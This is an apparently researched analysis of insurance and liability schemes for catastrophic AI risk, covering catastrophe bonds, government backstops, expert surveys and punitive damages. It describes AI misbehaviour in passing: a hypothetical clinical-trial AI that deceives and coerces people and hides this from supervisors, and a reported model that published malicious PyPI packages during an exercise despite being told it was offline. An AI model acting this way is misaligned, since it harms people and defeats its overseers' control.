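The bond also needs a trigger, and each option has a drawback. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, can be confirmed quickly but may not match the harm done. A trigger based on total losses across the industry avoids arguments about whose model was responsible, but it makes careful developers share the cost of losses caused by careless ones. One compromise in the article is to set the money aside as soon as a technical failure occurs and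 release it once a court has confirmed who is liable.

To reward safety, the fee would rise or fall with an index of each developer's practices, based on independent audits and tests. Nobody has built this index yet. Trout and colleagues write that investors know much less about frontier models than the developers do, so someone would still have to assess the risk in detail before a bond could be sold. They note that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover. AI bonds would also lack one of the usual attractions for investors because a serious AI disaster, unlike most hurricanes, would probably affect the stock market, and investors could lose money on their technology shares at the same time.

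### The government as insurer

Some losses are too large for any of these arrangements. Under the nuclear scheme, insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of such a loss, the nuclear industry jointly pays about the next $13 billion, and the government backs the rest. Trout and colleagues suggest something similar for AI. In return for its backing, the government could require better security from developers. It could also give insurers summary scores, which no private tester could provide, from classified tests of whether a model helps people make weapons.

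One objection is that developers will take less care if taxpayers are going to pay. Trout and colleagues reply that taxpayers are exposed anyway, since no government can credibly promise to abandon disaster victims or let a vital industry collapse. Under an explicit scheme, the government can at least charge developers for a guarantee they would otherwise get for nothing. But existing schemes price that guarantee poorly. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that the fee for nuclear cover depended on a plant's maximum power output, so operators paid no less for a safer reactor of the same size. Trout and colleagues describe the terrorism programme as a subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard.

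Trout's 2024 paper proposes requiring developers to buy cover from the government before training a model above a certain size. The price would depend on risk, as estimated by a regular survey of experts. The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays people more when their answer is more common than respondents predicted. If 30% of the experts said that a disaster had a 1-in-1,000 chance, and respondents had predicted that only 20% would say so, the answer would score ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.4. An answer rarer than predicted would get a negative score. In theory, people do best by answering honestly, as long as they expect most others to do the same.

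The survey would include developers, who would have an obvious reason to understate the danger. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee and ensuring that most respondents are independent. He would spend the fees on safety research, with more public money for projects that several developers chose to support.

This scheme partly answers the objection that no payout could make up for a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Trout accepts that neither the government nor the developer could pay after an existential disaster. But a fee charged beforehand can discourage risk even if victims are never compensated. For a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the fee would be $1 billion. If the fee fell in proportion to the risk, a developer that could halve the risk for less than $500 million would want to do so.

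The fee is only as accurate as the experts' estimate of the risk. If they had put the chance at 1 in 10,000, the fee would be $100 million, and the same safety work would no longer be worth paying for. The survey method rewards people for reporting what they believe, which doesn't help if most of them are wrong. In his later article, Trout concedes that pricing each company's risk is an undeniable challenge, but adds that regulators would struggle with it too.

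### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes charging developers for catastrophic risk when their systems cause smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Courts cannot collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or stops the courts from working. Weil would therefore let them award punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, when a system does limited harm in a way that reveals a much larger danger.

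His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm. A court also finds that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that disaster is $2 billion, which is divided among the participants, so each receives $20 million on top of the $100,000.

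This could make an ordinary insurance policy, whose limit keeps most of a catastrophe out of its price, more sensitive to catastrophic risk. Under Weil's rule, the possibility of a disaster would increase the damages for a small accident, which the insurer might actually have to pay. It would then want to know how much worse each accident could have been. (This works only where insurance may cover punitive damages, which some American states forbid.)

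Trout's 2024 paper raises four objections to using punitive damages after small accidents to make developers pay for the risk of larger ones. American courts have never used punitive damages this way, and doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. Small accidents that are good evidence of a larger danger may be hard to find. Courts' estimates of that danger would be erratic. And since developers couldn't predict court decisions, they might conclude that spending money on lawyers would protect them better than spending it on safety.

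Weil concedes much of the legal point. Courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and dislike awards that are many times the compensation, and in his example they are 200 times as large. He thinks legislation could change these rules. He also replies that any policy for reducing AI risk requires estimating the risk, and that a jury is better placed to do so because it has seen how the system failed. The jury has seen how that one system failed, but it still has no record from which to choose between a 0.2% chance of disaster and a 0.02% chance, which changes the punitive damages in his example by $1.8 billion.

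The proposal also depends on near misses happening. If only one in ten systems with this danger ever led to a lawsuit, the award would have to be $20 billion for developers to face the full expected cost, and few could pay that. Weil accepts that his approach works badly if catastrophes are likely to come without warning. It could also fail if the cheapest way to prevent small accidents did nothing to prevent large ones. He doubts that either is the case but offers no data. Tests of current models found a weak relationship between ordinary errors and severe misbehaviour, which gives some reason to worry that measures against small accidents may not prevent large ones.

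Weil also supports compulsory insurance, with requirements that rise as models become more dangerous. A developer that couldn't get a policy could release its model only by persuading its investors to provide enough capital to cover the risk. Trout would not let developers insure themselves this way, because he wants an outside insurer to examine them.

Weil and Trout disagree more sharply about the nuclear scheme. The Price-Anderson Act limits reactor owners' liability, and the public bears losses above the limit. Weil thinks this was tolerable for reactors because regulators knew how to make them safe, but that nobody can yet write rules that would make very capable AI safe. He wants developers and their insurers to carry the risk of the worst outcomes. Trout expects a high enough limit to do little damage, because he thinks that above some level of possible loss, which he doesn't specify,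 greater liability would hardly increase developers' safety efforts.

### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

No government or group of developers seems to have implemented any of these schemes by early December 2026. In September, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) was still proposing policies to help the United States develop a robust AI insurance market.

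In October, Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock-market listing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the insurance market's capacity, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Anthropic also disclosed that its insurance had not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. That settlement was smaller than the catastrophe cover Trout proposes that each frontier developer carry.

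## Whether insurance terms could draw developers into a safety coalition

A developer that joins a safety coalition takes on burdens that its rivals avoid. In its October filing, Anthropic warned that delaying or restricting a release for more safety testing could hurt its competitive position and its relationships with customers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Better insurance could make up for these burdens only if it were valuable enough to affect a developer's decisions, depended on conduct the coalition cares about, and were hard to obtain just by looking safe. It would also have to be unavailable to outsiders, who would otherwise have no reason to join.

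### What a discount is worth

Premiums for performance cover are small relative to a large developer's revenue. If the cover costs about as much as other technology liability insurance, a buyer pays perhaps 0.3% to 3% of the limit each year, or €45,000 to €450,000 for Mosaic's €15 million limit. Trout assumes an average of 2% to 3% for American property and casualty insurance as a whole, and Armilla's early warranty cost 3% to 5% of its limit. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it took in enough to cover the €450,000 premium about every four minutes.

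A 20% discount on the premium would save at most €90,000 a year. If postponing a release by a week cost Anthropic 1% of that week's revenue, the company would lose about $13 million.

Frontier developers aren't the main customers for this insurance. Most buyers sell applications or use AI in their own business. A small vendor might be glad to save €90,000, but it has little control over the dangers the coalition wants to reduce.

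Insurance against catastrophes would be a bigger reward. A 25% discount on Trout's proposed $2 billion policy would save $30 million to $50 million a year, which Anthropic earns in four to seven hours. That would pay for a lot of safety testing and might persuade a developer that was already close to joining, but it wouldn't make up for losing a large share of the market to a rival. For a small developer, the problem is the price, at least $120 million a year. Trout put Cohere's annualised revenue at about $100 million in 2025, so even with a modest discount, the policy would have cost more than the company took in.

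### Conduct, outsiders and appearances

Developers already have a commercial reason to reduce the everyday errors that performance insurance measures, such as hallucinations. Trout thinks they have much less reason to prevent rare catastrophes.

Trout finds some support in a survey of machine learning experts, about 70% of whom wanted safety research to have more priority. One version of the question gave biased AI decisions as an example of safety research, and another left them out. The share who wanted "more" or "much more" priority hardly changed, but fewer people chose "much more" when the examples included bias. Trout infers that experts think developers particularly neglect catastrophic risks. This is plausible, although a change in wording can affect answers for other reasons.

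Performance cover does little to separate coalition members from outsiders, since any vendor with an accurate product can apply. An insurer that turned away good customers for not belonging to the coalition would lose them to another insurer. If developers and insurers agreed to shut out other companies, they would also risk an antitrust case.

An insurer can still charge less when a customer brings good evidence. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use a customer's existing audit report to speed up assessment, and that reinsurers encourage insurers to require some standards as a minimum for cover. A coalition that audited its members would save insurers some work, and members could get a lower price. But a developer could pay for the same audit without joining. That's fine if the coalition mainly wants safe practices to spread, but it doesn't help one that needs members to share research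 or delay releases together.

Performance cover is better at discouraging false claims, because the insurer has to pay if a vendor has exaggerated its accuracy. Tomei and colleagues argue more broadly that insurance makes "safety-washing", or pretending to be safer than you are, less appealing. This works when the insurer loses money by being fooled. If the policy excludes biological attacks, the insurer doesn't lose money by believing a false claim about safeguards against them.

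### What frontier developers have bought

Much of the public information about frontier developers' own insurance comes from a Financial Times report of October 2025. OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with help from the broker Aon, according to a summary by Insurance Journal (2025). Another person told the newspaper that the figure was significantly lower, but everyone agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible losses from lawsuits. PYMNTS reports that Kevin Kalinich of Aon said the market lacked "enough capacity" for model providers.

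The lawsuits in question involved fairly conventional claims, not catastrophes. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) mentions copyright cases and a suit by the family of a teenager who died by suicide. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement alone was five times the highest figure reported for OpenAI's insurance cover. Developers were therefore short of insurance even without counting catastrophic risks such as a pathogen or an escaped AI agent.

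A year later, Anthropic told investors that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). EconoTimes reports that Anthropic also warned in the filing that insurers might lack the money and expertise to cover a severe incident. Companies list many possible risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that an insurer had refused Anthropic a policy. But it fits what Aon's Kalinich said about the market. A coalition that could get its members higher coverage limits would offer something developers have had trouble buying.

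Sellers reports that Anthropic also disclosed that its directors' and officers' insurance was becoming more expensive. This insurance pays when shareholders or others sue a company's leaders personally. It may give a coalition more influence than its price suggests. A rich company can pay its own damages, but the law sometimes prevents it from reimbursing its directors, who then have a personal reason to want insurance. W. R. Berkley's "absolute" AI exclusion applies to such policies. If insurers offered coalition members a policy without this kind of exclusion, executives might value it far more than a discount.

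The drawback is that most claims on these policies concern investors' losses. The insurer would want to know whether the company had told shareholders the truth about its safety practices, which is useful, but it would care less about whether the practices were any good.

### Paying for their own disasters

OpenAI has discussed self-insurance, which means setting aside its own money to pay claims. It could put the money into a captive insurance subsidiary, which Trout would not accept under his mandate. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* says OpenAI might draw on the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors. Anthropic was already using some of its own money for the copyright settlement, though EconoFact notes that the amount is unclear.

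Self-insurance avoids moral hazard in one respect, because the company still bears its own losses. But no outsider inspects the company or can refuse to cover it. A developer content with this arrangement gains little from better insurance terms.

A company can insure itself only up to the value of what it owns. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. Let p be the yearly chance of a disaster, L the damage and A the company's assets. If courts hold the company fully liable, the expected cost to society and the expected cost to the company are

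society: p × L

company: p × min(L, A)

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets could spend $50 million a year to halve the annual chance of a $100 billion disaster, from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The work would save society an expected $100 million a year but save the developer only $20 million, so a developer that cared only about money wouldn't do it. A $2 billion insurance policy would barely change this, because the insurer would save an expected $2 million a year. Together the two companies would save $22 million, less than half of what the work costs.

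Trout thinks commercial insurers could cover at most roughly $20 billion of liability for one company. Using figures from 2025, he finds it extremely unlikely that a liability of that size would bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, but very plausible that it would bankrupt many of the start-ups. He is unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have been able to raise the money from investors.

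Anthropic has since become much richer. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, puts the company's money on hand at $131 billion, enough to pay a $20 billion bill six times. However, Rijo reports that the company has also committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing. A disaster that drove away customers could therefore put it in financial trouble well before the damages reached $131 billion.

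Trout was surprised to conclude that being judgment-proof is not the main reason developers neglect catastrophes. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. For a start-up that is losing money, falling behind competitors is a more obvious threat than a rare disaster. Similarly, Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever others do, but will take further steps to pace frontier development only if the rest of the industry does too. The most valuable thing a coalition can offer such a developer is probably rivals' agreement to the same limits.

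### Pressure from customers and lenders

A large developer may not need insurance to survive, but it may need it to make sales. Trout says that general liability and cyber policies are practically a requirement for developers that want large businesses as customers. Trout and colleagues cite surveys in which about 60% of business leaders admitted slowing their use of AI because they feared errors and malfunctions, and over 90% wanted insurance designed for frontier AI. (It costs nothing to say so in a survey, and fewer would want it at the prices insurers might charge.)

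This demand could reach a developer through its customers. For example, a hospital might buy an AI scheduling agent and require the vendor to carry AI liability insurance. The insurer would examine the model behind the agent and, if it seemed too risky, raise the premium or refuse coverage. The vendor would then have a reason to switch to another developer's model.

A higher premium would rarely be enough to make the vendor switch models. If the vendor pays $100,000 a year for insurance and $2 million for access to the model, a safer model that cut the premium by 20% would save it $20,000, the same as a model that cost 1% less.

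An insurer's refusal is much more serious, because the vendor would lose the hospital's business. If, for illustration, 10% of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who needed an insurable model, about $6.8 billion a year would be at stake at its third-quarter rate. Even a tenth of that would be far larger than any discount on Anthropic's own insurance. But insurers would have to act similarly, because the vendor needs only one of them to offer coverage.

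Developers can also weaken this pressure by promising to cover their customers' losses. According to Sellers, Anthropic disclosed uncapped indemnities in its filing, and Tomei and colleagues say that AI providers have offered unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. A developer that makes such a promise has less need for an insurer and may not care much about the insurer's opinion of its model. The size of this effect depends on which losses the promise includes and whether the developer could pay if thousands of customers claimed at once.

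Lenders might make similar demands. Just as banks have required terrorism insurance, lenders financing data centres could ask AI developers for catastrophe cover. A lender would want enough insurance for the developer to survive and keep paying its bills, which might be much less than the amount needed to compensate everyone the developer had harmed.

### Which models would benefit

The scheduling vendor's insurer would prefer a model that makes few scheduling mistakes and a developer that gives notice of updates and keeps old versions available. Detailed logs would help the insurer settle claims. It would also have good reason to favour models that resist prompt injection, which could make the agent leak patients' records.

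The insurer would also want an agent that stays within its permissions, which is close to what a coalition worried about loss of control wants. *AI Risk Monitoring Failed. Claude Explained The Evidence Away* (Hinton, 2026) asks, as Erin Kenneally did in an essay a year earlier, whether a vendor's liability policy would cover lawsuits from customers whose systems its AI agents had entered without permission or whose data the agents had destroyed.

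By the time Hinton wrote, Anthropic had described a real case of unauthorised access. Claude Mythos 5 was told that it had no internet access during a hacking exercise, but a setup mistake had connected it. It opened a disposable email account and published three versions of a malicious package on PyPI, a public software repository, and fifteen outside computers installed the package. Anthropic believes that all fifteen were isolated machines run by security companies, so the harm was probably small.

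An insurer that had to pay for break-ins like this would want to test for them directly, and might charge vendors less if they used a model that stopped when it detected signs that its target was real. That would reward a developer for reducing a severe form of misbehaviour, even though the insurer only wanted to avoid claims.

The same insurer would have no reason to care about some of the other dangers. If the model gives a stranger instructions for making a pathogen, nobody makes a claim against a company that sells scheduling software. The insurer also has no stake in models that a developer has not released, including any it may be testing internally. And if insurers follow Trout and colleagues' advice to exclude losses that begin with a failure at the model's developer, they will have less reason to examine the underlying model.

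Customers' insurers try not to cover too many products built on one model. They could therefore reward a developer for having an unpopular model, whether or not that model is safe.

### Mistaking accuracy for safety

A guarantee backed by a well-known insurer gives buyers good evidence about a product's accuracy, but they may wrongly conclude that someone has checked the product for every serious risk. A vendor might encourage this mistake by advertising its AI as "insured" without saying what the insurance covers.

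Such a mistake could leave people less safe than having no guarantee. In the earlier example of careful and careless developers, learning that a developer had met an accuracy target lowered the estimated chance of a disaster from 1.25 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. Suppose a customer's own safeguards would halve the risk. Without the guarantee, the customer uses them and faces a risk of 0.625 in 1,000. If the guarantee persuades the customer that the safeguards are unnecessary and the customer drops them, the risk is 1 in 1,000, which is 60% higher.

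Whether buyers make this mistake is a separate question, but Trout and colleagues provide evidence of a related problem among insurers. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while in another survey only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups and questions, and a company without a mature system might still manage its risks adequately. Even so, the gap suggests that professional risk assessors can be too easily reassured.

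Researchers could get more direct evidence by showing two groups of corporate buyers the same product, telling only one group about its accuracy guarantee, and asking both how well the product resists misuse. If the group that knew about the guarantee gave higher ratings, the insurer could require vendors to state next to the guarantee what the insurer had tested and which harms the policy excluded. This disclosure would cost almost nothing, although vendors might not like it.

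### Terms that would reward safer conduct

Insurers could require developers to keep safeguards such as a filter for requests about pathogens or strict limits on what an agent can access during testing. A filter will also block some legitimate work. If a model receives a billion requests a day and the filter wrongly blocks one in 100,000, it will turn away 10,000 harmless requests a day.

The insurer must also decide what to do when a developer breaks the condition. If it refuses to pay, the victims may get nothing unless the developer can afford to pay them. A gentler rule would raise the deductible, for example from $1 million to $10 million, if the developer had switched off a required safeguard. The victims could still recover from the policy, and the developer would have a good reason to leave the safeguard on.

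Someone would have to check that the safeguards worked. If an outside team charged $500,000 each quarter to test a developer's models, the testing would cost $2 million a year, about four times the highest premium estimated above for performance cover, so no insurer could pay for it out of the premium. A coalition might fund the testing and give insurers the results, provided that the testers kept changing their methods so developers could not train their models to pass.

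Incident reporting would help insurers learn about dangers that have not yet led to claims. Trout and colleagues recommend a shared incident database and want insurers to encourage or require a structured technical report before settling a major claim. They also propose a voluntary, anonymised reporting system at NIST, the US standards agency, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. An insurer could make reporting near misses a condition of cover.

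Honest reporting can be expensive for a company, because a report may give an opponent evidence in court or lead the insurer to raise the premium. The insurer could promise not to charge more for a near miss that the developer reported promptly. It would then be less able to price the risk but would learn more about it, which may be worthwhile when claims are so rare.

Trout and colleagues also suggest that insurers work with frontier developers to monitor how policyholders use AI and whether their controls work. Developers already handle the traffic to their models, so this could be cheaper than sending inspectors to every vendor. But customers would lose some privacy, and a developer might have to supply evidence that its own model had caused a loss.

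An insurer has little reason to enforce a rule against misuse if the policy excludes the harm that misuse causes. It might check the safeguards only after an accident, while looking for grounds to reject another claim. Covering part of the harm would give it a reason to enforce the rule. At the rates Trout expects for catastrophe insurance, $100 million of cover for third parties harmed through misuse would cost $6 million to $10 million a year. A large developer could easily afford this, and the limit would be about large enough for an insurer to take the risk seriously. But in a $100 billion disaster, the policy would pay for only a thousandth of the damage.
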